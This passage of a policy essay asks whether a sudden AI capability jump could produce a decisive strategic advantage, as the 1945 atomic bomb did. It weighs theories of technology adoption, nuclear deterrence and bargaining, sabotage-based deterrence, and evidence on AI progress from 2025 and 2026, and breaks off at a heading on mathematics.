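Their distinction helps explain the contrast between 1945 and the years that followed. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 without expecting to face atomic bombs, and could not undo that choice when the bombs appeared. Stalin knew about the bomb when he blockaded Berlin, and presumably started the crisis because he thought he could manage the risk.

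A sudden jump should therefore have its greatest coercive effect on disputes already under way when it happens. Once other governments know about the capability, they can avoid some confrontations, prepare for others and look for ways to make its owner hesitate. The advantage may last, but it will produce fewer dramatic concessions. This prediction is difficult to test because very few sudden jumps have happened in the middle of a war, and in the best-known case the Soviet Union attacked Japan three days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

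### Money and reorganization

Studies of coercion usually take for granted that the stronger side can use its weapons. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines how states become able to use them. He defines a military innovation as a new way of fighting, and owning a new device is only part of it. He argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on its financial cost, including whether civilian industry already makes the necessary equipment, and on how much an armed force has to reorganize, retrain and change its idea of its purpose.

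The aircraft carrier required a great deal of both. Britain completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, in 1918, but the ship alone did not give it lasting command of carrier warfare. The Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many officers in every major navy still expected battleships to decide wars and carriers to scout for them.

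The United States and Japan did more to develop the carrier as a striking force. In December 1941, 23 years after *Argus* entered service, Japan sent six carriers together to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Carriers were old by then, but Japan had a new organization that could launch hundreds of aircraft from several moving ships and direct them as one force.

Few other countries adopted large carriers. They are very expensive, and a navy needs years of practice to operate aircraft from them safely. The Soviet Union relied mainly on submarines, missiles and land-based aircraft to threaten American carriers. The difficulty of copying carriers helped the United States keep its lead for decades.

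Horowitz's theory implies that an innovation requiring little reorganization can change the balance of power quickly, but rivals with enough money can soon copy it. One that requires deep reorganization takes longer to matter, but the states that master it may stay ahead for a long time. If such an innovation is also cheap, younger or more flexible organizations may gain at the expense of established powers.

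Nuclear weapons were among the faster cases of adoption. They required huge spending on factories and scarce materials but comparatively little change in how armed forces worked. The United States delivered the first bombs with a modified version of an existing bomber and one specially trained unit. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Although the bomb was relatively easy to adopt, the United States was still short of trained crews and assembly teams in 1948. A forecaster who treats the atomic bomb as the normal case will probably expect other military technologies to take effect sooner than they do.

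### General-purpose technologies

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines how technical revolutions change the ranking of the leading economies over the longer term. He argues that the largest gains come from *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computing, which improve work in many industries, but only after firms have redesigned equipment, trained workers and developed further inventions. He therefore thinks too much weight is given to invention in a common account, in which one country invents something important, dominates the new industry and uses the profits to overtake its rivals.

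On this account, the country that spreads the technology most widely wins, and spreading it takes decades. Ding stresses ordinary engineers and technicians more than star scientists, because thousands of firms have to adapt the technology to their own needs.

Ding supports the argument with three historical cases:

- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** Ding attributes its rise to the gradual spread of machinery through many trades more than to its dominance in cotton textiles.
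- **The United States in the second.** Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry, but American firms were better at spreading machine tools and standardized manufacturing, and the United States became the leading economy.
- **Japan in the late twentieth century.** Japanese firms took the lead in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding connects with the wider spread of computing in the American economy.

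Three cases can't rule out other explanations, such as population, natural resources or war. Ding's theory also explains economic leadership over decades, so it does not exclude a weapon winning a concession in a week. He would expect a sudden jump in a general-purpose technology to bring little immediate change in the ranking of the great powers and perhaps a large change later. The country that made the breakthrough might not gain the most.

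### What the adoption theories imply for AI

AI could fit either theory, depending on what a state does with it. Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that if commercial firms drive AI forward, it will probably spread quickly and first movers will soon lose their advantage. Military uses with no commercial counterpart could give a more lasting lead. Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* and expected AI to transform armed forces broadly and slowly.

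Narayanan and Kapoor and *Superpowers and AGI* make arguments about slow or costly adoption that are close to Ding's theory. Aschenbrenner disputes the comparison with earlier technologies. He expects future AI systems to work much like remote employees, whom a firm could hire without first redesigning everything around them. If AI could also train itself for each job, rewrite old software and plan the reorganization, some of the delays that Horowitz and Ding describe would shrink. Their historical cases can't test this, because electric motors and aircraft carriers did not help people work out how to use them.

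Such systems would shorten some delays more than others. An AI might write a new military doctrine in an afternoon, but officers would still have to trust it, crews would have to practice with real equipment, and a legislature might have to fund the change. Easier adoption would also help rivals if they could obtain similar systems. By Horowitz's reasoning, an AI that removed the need for reorganization would give its owner an advantage sooner, but that advantage might not last as long unless the owner could keep the models and computing power from others.

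## Arguments about a decisive AI lead, and how far the 1945 case applies

If AI could help its users adopt it, strategic change might come sooner than it did with electricity or the aircraft carrier. Whether that change could amount to a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on nuclear weapons, because some states that might lose an AI race could destroy the winner's cities. Writers who expect sudden change think AI could remove that ability within a few years, or even months. Those who expect delay think these states would keep it, which would limit what any winner could demand.

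### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would complete its *takeoff*, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, before its nearest rival began its own. In past races for important technologies, the gap between leader and follower was usually a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before any rival started and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage also depends on what everybody else has. A technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

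*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the gap in capabilities is what counts, and that no threshold gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week early. The size of the gap depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on the lead in months. If one country is six months ahead and AI capability doubles every year, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable.

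The usual reason for expecting such fast progress is that AI could take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would equal a million researchers. Even if this made AI advance only ten times faster, they note, a decade of progress would fit into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old rate. They don't treat an intelligence explosion as certain, since the improvements might level off, but they think slower gains could still put one state far ahead.

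### From better AI to better weapons

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI research could become a military lead because billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

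Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a decisive lead in AI could do. He puts the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If a century of progress took just under a decade, each year would bring a little more than ten years of progress at the ordinary rate. A lead of two or three years in superintelligence would then roughly match the coalition's lead over Iraq. But a six-month lead would equal only five or six years of ordinary military progress, so the claim that months might be enough needs a separate argument. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking,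 or threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, before their owner had deployed new weapons widely. This claim is much more speculative than the comparison with 1991.

The Gulf War also had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war is good evidence that a technological lead can win battles quickly, but not that it can bring world domination.

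Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that this example combines. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat others with cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear it. Aschenbrenner expects a strategic monopoly. He thinks better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He acknowledges that unknown limits and frictions could slow this down.

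### Why a nuclear arsenal might survive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the opposing case in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between the size of a country's economy and its ability to defend itself. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its arsenal makes it quite safe from invasion, and American power has not stopped it from building more bombs. On this view, the United States would still be vulnerable to those bombs even if AI made its economy many times larger.

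Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction. The stronger wrestler can win even if his opponent cares more about winning. In the auction, each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state with more at stake can outbid a stronger one. A nuclear-armed government fighting for its survival would therefore be hard to coerce, however far behind it was in AI. An AI lead could still matter a great deal against countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes over marginal territory. For example, Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

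Fearon's argument works only if the weaker state can still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying every weapon, disabling the communications that carry launch orders, or stopping the missiles that survived. They think AI would help with all of these tasks but would probably not make any of them reliable.

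Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers look more vulnerable because AI is good at searching large collections of satellite images, but their owners can protect them without advanced AI by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving at night. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders in case an attack destroys the country.

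A first strike would have to succeed against nearly all of these at once. Suppose a rival has 60 hidden submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 55 percent chance of destroying all 60. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.98 percent chance against each. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a single decoy might fool the same sensor every time.

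Nobody could properly test such an attack in advance. Probing the enemy's real command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to trust the AI, knowing that China had a strong motive to deceive it.

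Even if the technology changed overnight, Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and political approval to take longer. He also points out that the United States did not act on its nuclear monopoly, and that it later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan to far less advanced opponents. These examples show that a country can have technical superiority without political control, but they are weaker than his technical arguments. For most of the monopoly, the American arsenal was too small to carry out the war plans, and a long occupation is a different task from disarming an enemy in an hour.

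A first strike might also be tempting even if some enemy weapons would survive it. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing dispute between academics, who mostly think that even a few surviving weapons make a first strike pointless, and supporters of "damage limitation", who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The American government has long pursued damage limitation. If its leaders believed that they could use AI to destroy nine-tenths of an enemy's arsenal, they might make bolder threats even though they could not escape retaliation.

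Winter-Levy and Lalwani's larger concession is that an arsenal might be temporarily vulnerable if AI improved faster than other states could adapt. Rivals would notice new satellites and interceptors, but they might not notice that an AI had become much better at interpreting data the leader already collected.

### What cheap production could change

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that deterrence has survived mainly because a successful first strike would have cost too much. He thinks a large AI lead could make such a strike affordable by the mid-2030s. The attacker would need interceptors to stop any missiles that survived its strike, and interceptors currently cost more than the missiles they stop. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile's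 stayed the same, the rival could no longer overwhelm the defense by building more missiles.

His argument doesn't depend on robots, because aerospace companies spend much of their money on engineers, lawyers and administrators, whose work AI could do. Two American rocket companies put 28 to 48 percent of their spending into research and development, and another 21 or 22 percent into sales and administration.

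These figures support a smaller fall in cost than the one in the example. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, whereas Pimpale forecasts a reduction of about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even if AI eliminated all research and administration spending at the two companies, 31 to 51 percent of their costs would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in production. Pimpale expects some, because testing and design account for most of the price of many components. A device that determines which way a satellite is pointing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

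But an attacker might not need the hundredfold reduction. If interceptors and missiles cost the same, a state with a much larger economy could outspend its rival.

Cheap satellites could also help with the search. Pimpale proposes a large network of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and laser satellites, which could detect even a stationary one within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, and the radar satellites would also watch for mobile launchers. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the moral barriers to launching one.

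The disagreement is mostly about which side could adapt more cheaply. Netting and decoys cost very little, but extra submarines and missile silos are expensive, and a state without advanced AI would pay the pre-AI price for them. Neither position has much evidence behind it, because no country has tried to maintain its deterrent against an opponent that could produce weapons at a tenth of the cost.

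Pimpale's projects would take years to build, and rivals could see many of them under construction. That would give a threatened state time to protect its arsenal, but also a reason to attack while it still could.

### How speed alone can cause a war

Wars destroy things, so there is normally some peaceful bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states may still fight because one of them can't trust the other to keep the bargain. Powell (2006) shows that this can happen when power shifts quickly, even if both sides know exactly how strong each side is.

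Suppose two states divide something worth 1 unit every year, forever. Each counts a unit next year as worth 0.9 of a unit now, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. Either state can start a war. The winner gets the whole stream, and the fighting takes 0.5 units from each side once. One state leads in AI, makes all the offers and gives up no more than it has to. For now, the weaker state has an even chance of winning a war.

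If the weaker state fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the 0.5 it loses by fighting, which is 4.5. If AI will cut its chance of winning to 0.1 by next year, fighting then will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5, or 0.5, so from next year the leader can keep the peace with an offer worth 0.5 in total. This year the leader can offer at most the whole of the year's unit. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.45, to the weaker state, which does better by fighting now.

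If the rival's chance of winning falls by only 0.04 in a year, to 0.46, fighting next year will still be worth 4.1 to it. Peace can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 4.1, or 4.69. Fighting now is worth only 4.5, so the leader can secure peace by giving the rival 0.81 of this year's unit.

| | Sudden shift | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state's chance of winning this year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
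| Its chance of winning next year | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Value to it of fighting this year | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Value to it of fighting next year | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Most that peace can be worth to it | 1.45 | 4.69 |
| Result | War | A deal exists |

After ten years of the gradual shift, the weaker state's chance of winning is also 0.1, but the leader can keep the peace throughout by offering it a slightly smaller share each year. Only the sudden shift makes the weaker state fight. With these numbers, it fights if its chance of winning falls by more than about six percentage points in a year.

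In the sudden case, both states would be better off if they could agree to split the stream evenly forever, because each would get 5, compared with 4.5 from war. But next year the leader will have no reason to honor the agreement, and the weaker state knows this.

Assuming that the leader makes all the offers makes war more likely, but that assumption alone does not produce the result. In Powell's more general version, the leader can credibly promise the weaker state everything except what the leader could expect to win by fighting. Next year, with a 0.9 chance of victory, the leader could expect 8.5 from a war. That leaves up to 1.5 for the weaker state and makes peace worth at most 2.35 to it today, still far below the 4.5 it could expect from fighting now. In this version, war becomes unavoidable when the weaker state's chance of victory falls by more than about 16 points in a year.

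The damage from war also matters. If each side lost 4 units in a war instead of 0.5, fighting now would be worth only 1 unit to the weaker state, and the leader could match that by handing over this year's unit. The weaker state would then accept even the sudden shift. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage, which is a good reason to doubt that a government would start one just because it was falling behind in AI.

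### Why the example may not describe a real AI race

In the example, the weaker state knows that its position is about to collapse. Real governments would be much less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But peace would hold only if the weaker state had considerable doubt that its position would collapse. Under the example's original numbers, a state that thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.5 would still fight if it put the probability of the fall above about 15 percent.

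*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's theory to argue that states run a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any of them builds superintelligence. But a state that can foresee an attack might choose not to provoke one. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that a fast shift in power isn't enough to explain preventive war, and that the attacker must also be unsure what its rival is doing. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq over a nuclear program that turned out not to exist.

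This is only partly reassuring for AI, since a government might struggle to prove that a large data center was not training a dangerous system.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps, by contrast, sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI in which states can only guess how far their rivals have got, and argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. A slow race might therefore increase the risk of misjudgment that she describes, while reducing the risk Powell describes, which comes from promises that a state can't make binding. However, *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that rapid progress will create more military secrets and leave leaders less time to find a peaceful deal, even if one exists. A fast race would be safer only if it were also unusually open, and states that expect to win a decisive advantage have little reason to be open.

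### Sabotage as deterrence

A lagging state could try to stop its rival's project without starting a full war. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such an attempt already exists and could deter any state from trying to monopolize superintelligence. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious attacks a state could make on a rival's AI projects. The state would begin by spying on AI companies. It might then recruit insiders or use hackers to spoil a training run, so that the finished system performed badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

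Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leader could protect itself. Burying a data center could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not protect against insiders or hackers. They want states to make the threat more stable by agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, moving data centers away from cities and allowing inspections, so that no state attacks a data center that only runs chatbots.

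In the bargaining example, sabotage could prevent a war if it slowed the shift in power from 40 points a year to four. It could also start one if the leader treated the sabotage as an act of war.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a government that sabotages an AI project has to act first, on a guess about how dangerous the project will become. A government that launches a nuclear retaliation is responding to evidence that an attack has begun, whether from explosions or from sensors that detect incoming missiles. Sabotage also has to come early. Pimpale warns that it would achieve little once the leader had finished training sufficiently capable systems.

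The threat also depends on what the lagging state fears. IAPS says this kind of deterrence assumes, among other things, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a state that trusted its nuclear arsenal would have much less reason to take such a risk. One historical example also weighs somewhat against the theory. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

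Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, propose a framework for judging when a race for AGI would tempt states to attack. Experts differ widely on how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the range and Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end.

Other writers prefer not to rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasize resilience and want the United States to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons whether or not it wins the race.

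*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. This promise faces the same difficulty as the bargain in Powell's model. Breaking it might damage the country's reputation, but that damage could look trivial beside the gains from dominating the world. The leaders who made the promise might also lose office or change their minds. Still, a modest amount of reassurance for a limited time might be enough to prevent an attack, because rivals may doubt that the United States could gain a decisive advantage at all, and they may expect to catch up.

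### Two different nuclear comparisons

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often confuse the sudden improvement in explosives with the chain reaction inside a bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains why the two are separate. A pile of uranium does very little until it reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction runs far faster than the people who assembled it can respond. AI might behave similarly if, beyond some level of ability, it could keep improving itself. This comparison underlies Bostrom's fast takeoff and the "intelligence recursion".

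The historical jump in explosive power came from moving from chemical reactions to nuclear ones, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Chain reactions did not cause the jump, since older explosives used them too.

She also considers whether the historical jump occurred because the need for a critical mass ruled out weak early bombs. This could explain only a tiny part of the jump. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

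Japan's surrender came after the United States had the weapon, so it is not evidence about either comparison. Someone could be right that AI will improve itself explosively and wrong that other governments would then give in, or the reverse.

### Which way the differences cut

The atomic bomb's effect on Japan in August 1945 is a misleading guide to what AI could do to a strong opponent, because Japan was already close to defeat and nearly all its leaders wanted to end the war. Governments facing a rival's AI lead in peacetime would have no such reason to give in, which suggests that strategic change would come some time after the jump in capability.

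Japan also could not retaliate with atomic weapons, whereas the United States, China and Russia can. This is another reason to expect delay when the opponent is one of those three, unless AI removes its ability to strike back. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and 1945 may be a fairly good precedent for one that is already losing a war against a state with far better AI.

However, the 1945 case applies less well to the supply of weapons. The United States had used its only two finished bombs by 9 August, and for years afterwards it was short of bombs, aircraft and crews. A company that has trained an AI model can copy it almost for free and run as many copies as its computers allow. This could remove much of the delay between having a working weapon and having a usable stock, especially for cyberattacks, where the software is the weapon. The supply of drones and missiles would still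 depend on how fast factories could build them.

Easy copying would also help thieves. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Aschenbrenner worries that China could steal a finished model and, if it had enough chips, use it to start its own intelligence explosion. So copying could bring the political effects of a lead sooner but also shorten the lead. Which effect matters more depends on how well the leader guards its models.

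A government could use AI in finance, espionage, factories and weapons design, whereas it could use an atomic bomb only to threaten or destroy. This gives the country in the lead more routes to influence, but many of them require the slow changes in firms and armed forces that Horowitz and Ding describe. Fearon expects a lag between any AI-designed weapon and its use, because people have to build factories, agree on thousands of details and train with the result. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI could help people build the next weapon, because it could shorten some of these steps by doing the planning.

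Ownership is another difference that probably favors delay. The American government owned every bomb, and Truman could stop the bombing with a single order. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government would have to buy it, regulate it or take it over before turning it into military power. Meanwhile, the companies often sell to customers in many countries.

But other states may not wait for those steps. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company whose AlphaGo program mastered the game Go, as an extension of American state power. A rival could therefore react to a company's breakthrough before the company's own government had made any use of it. Strategic change might then come early, as an arms race or an attack, even though the leader had not coerced anyone.

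The bomb also surprised Japan when the country was already committed to a war, which is when Downes and Glaser would expect a new weapon to be most coercive. AI companies announce many of their advances, so other governments have years to prepare, avoid confrontations or protect their arsenals. A secret breakthrough during a war would be more like the 1945 case.

### What a single precedent can do

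The nuclear case can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many don't depend on a close resemblance. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe a new situation more exactly, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with MAIM. Others use nuclear history to warn about policies that are likely to fail. Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies that people take seriously, because governments once debated ideas as ambitious as Baruch's plan for international control.

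None of these uses lets anyone predict how quickly an AI lead would produce a surrender. Hatz notes that nuclear history offers a single case with no direct counterfactual, and that its records may be biased. The review included only works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, so it can show how scholars use the analogy but not how often it misleads.

The warnings from nuclear history are more useful because they can reveal a plan's hidden assumptions. One work in the review, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that key ideas would still leak from an AI project with similar security, and that rivals would stay close behind. If so, a leader should not count on a long, safe period in which to decide how to use its advantage.

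A second warning concerns Aschenbrenner's plan for ending the race. He suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on AI. Baruch's plan was a similar offer, made while only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union did not accept it. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues blame the failure on the Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. Aschenbrenner's offer would instead come when only one side was vulnerable.

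## Observation: what has followed AI advances in 2025 and 2026

AI improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, so some of these arguments can now be compared with events. Nobody gained the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner describes. But smaller gains have to pass through the same steps before they produce a political result, and the dates show which steps took longest.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The clearest sign of a sudden improvement comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 22 November 2026 it published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came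 next in a text, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss, a measure of the models' error in predicting the next token, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A year of progress at the old rate raised the typical probability of the right token by about 2 percent of its previous value, compared with about 17 percent at the new rate.

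GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, came out in November, about nine months after the break. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by about 0.117, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate, so the jump is about four and a half years by AI Impacts' method. That is a lot for such a young field, but the same method gives about 7,000 years for the Nagasaki bomb, and OpenAI's jump took several models.

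Even this modest jump may be partly a measurement error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the break, and the tokenization change came too early to explain a bend in 2026.

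A more serious objection is that the old rate was unusually slow. Loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power it had already accumulated.

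If so, it makes more sense to compare the new rate with the average for the whole period. The total fall was about 0.19 over four years, or just under 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is about three times that. The backlog explanation also predicts that the rate will drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but nine months of data can't show whether it will.

### Broader measures of capability

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, companies use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this second stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same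 loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss therefore did not reflect a large advance before 2026, and it could overstate the advance since then.

Broader measures do not show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many standard tests into one score. Neither the ECI nor a second index, the MCI, departs from its trend when OpenAI's loss does, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which loss would not capture.

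Google DeepMind's figures also point to steady progress. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

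A few weeks later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, so that the overall rate stays the same. But the October report is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measurement.

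Progress did speed up at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's study of the company, which used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

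*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, its speedup was a delayed version of OpenAI's rather than a second speedup for the industry.

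If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate of progress should keep rising as the models improve, but if Anthropic has only caught up with a training method, the rate should stay at its new level. nostalgebraist finds that progress since each break has so far looked roughly linear, though the data are sparse.

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it examined. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress seems to have sped up most on the kinds of task that companies were training models to do.

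### Jumps by individual models

Individual models have sometimes moved ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) uses the ECI to argue that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity skills alarmed many people, brought more than eight months of progress in two months. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a jump of about six months.

Such figures depend on the scale. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks that take a person between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from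 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise in the time horizon could reflect a part of the scale where difficulty barely increases with length, as well as a better model.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This makes it harder for a government to tell how far ahead a rival is.

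### Mathematics

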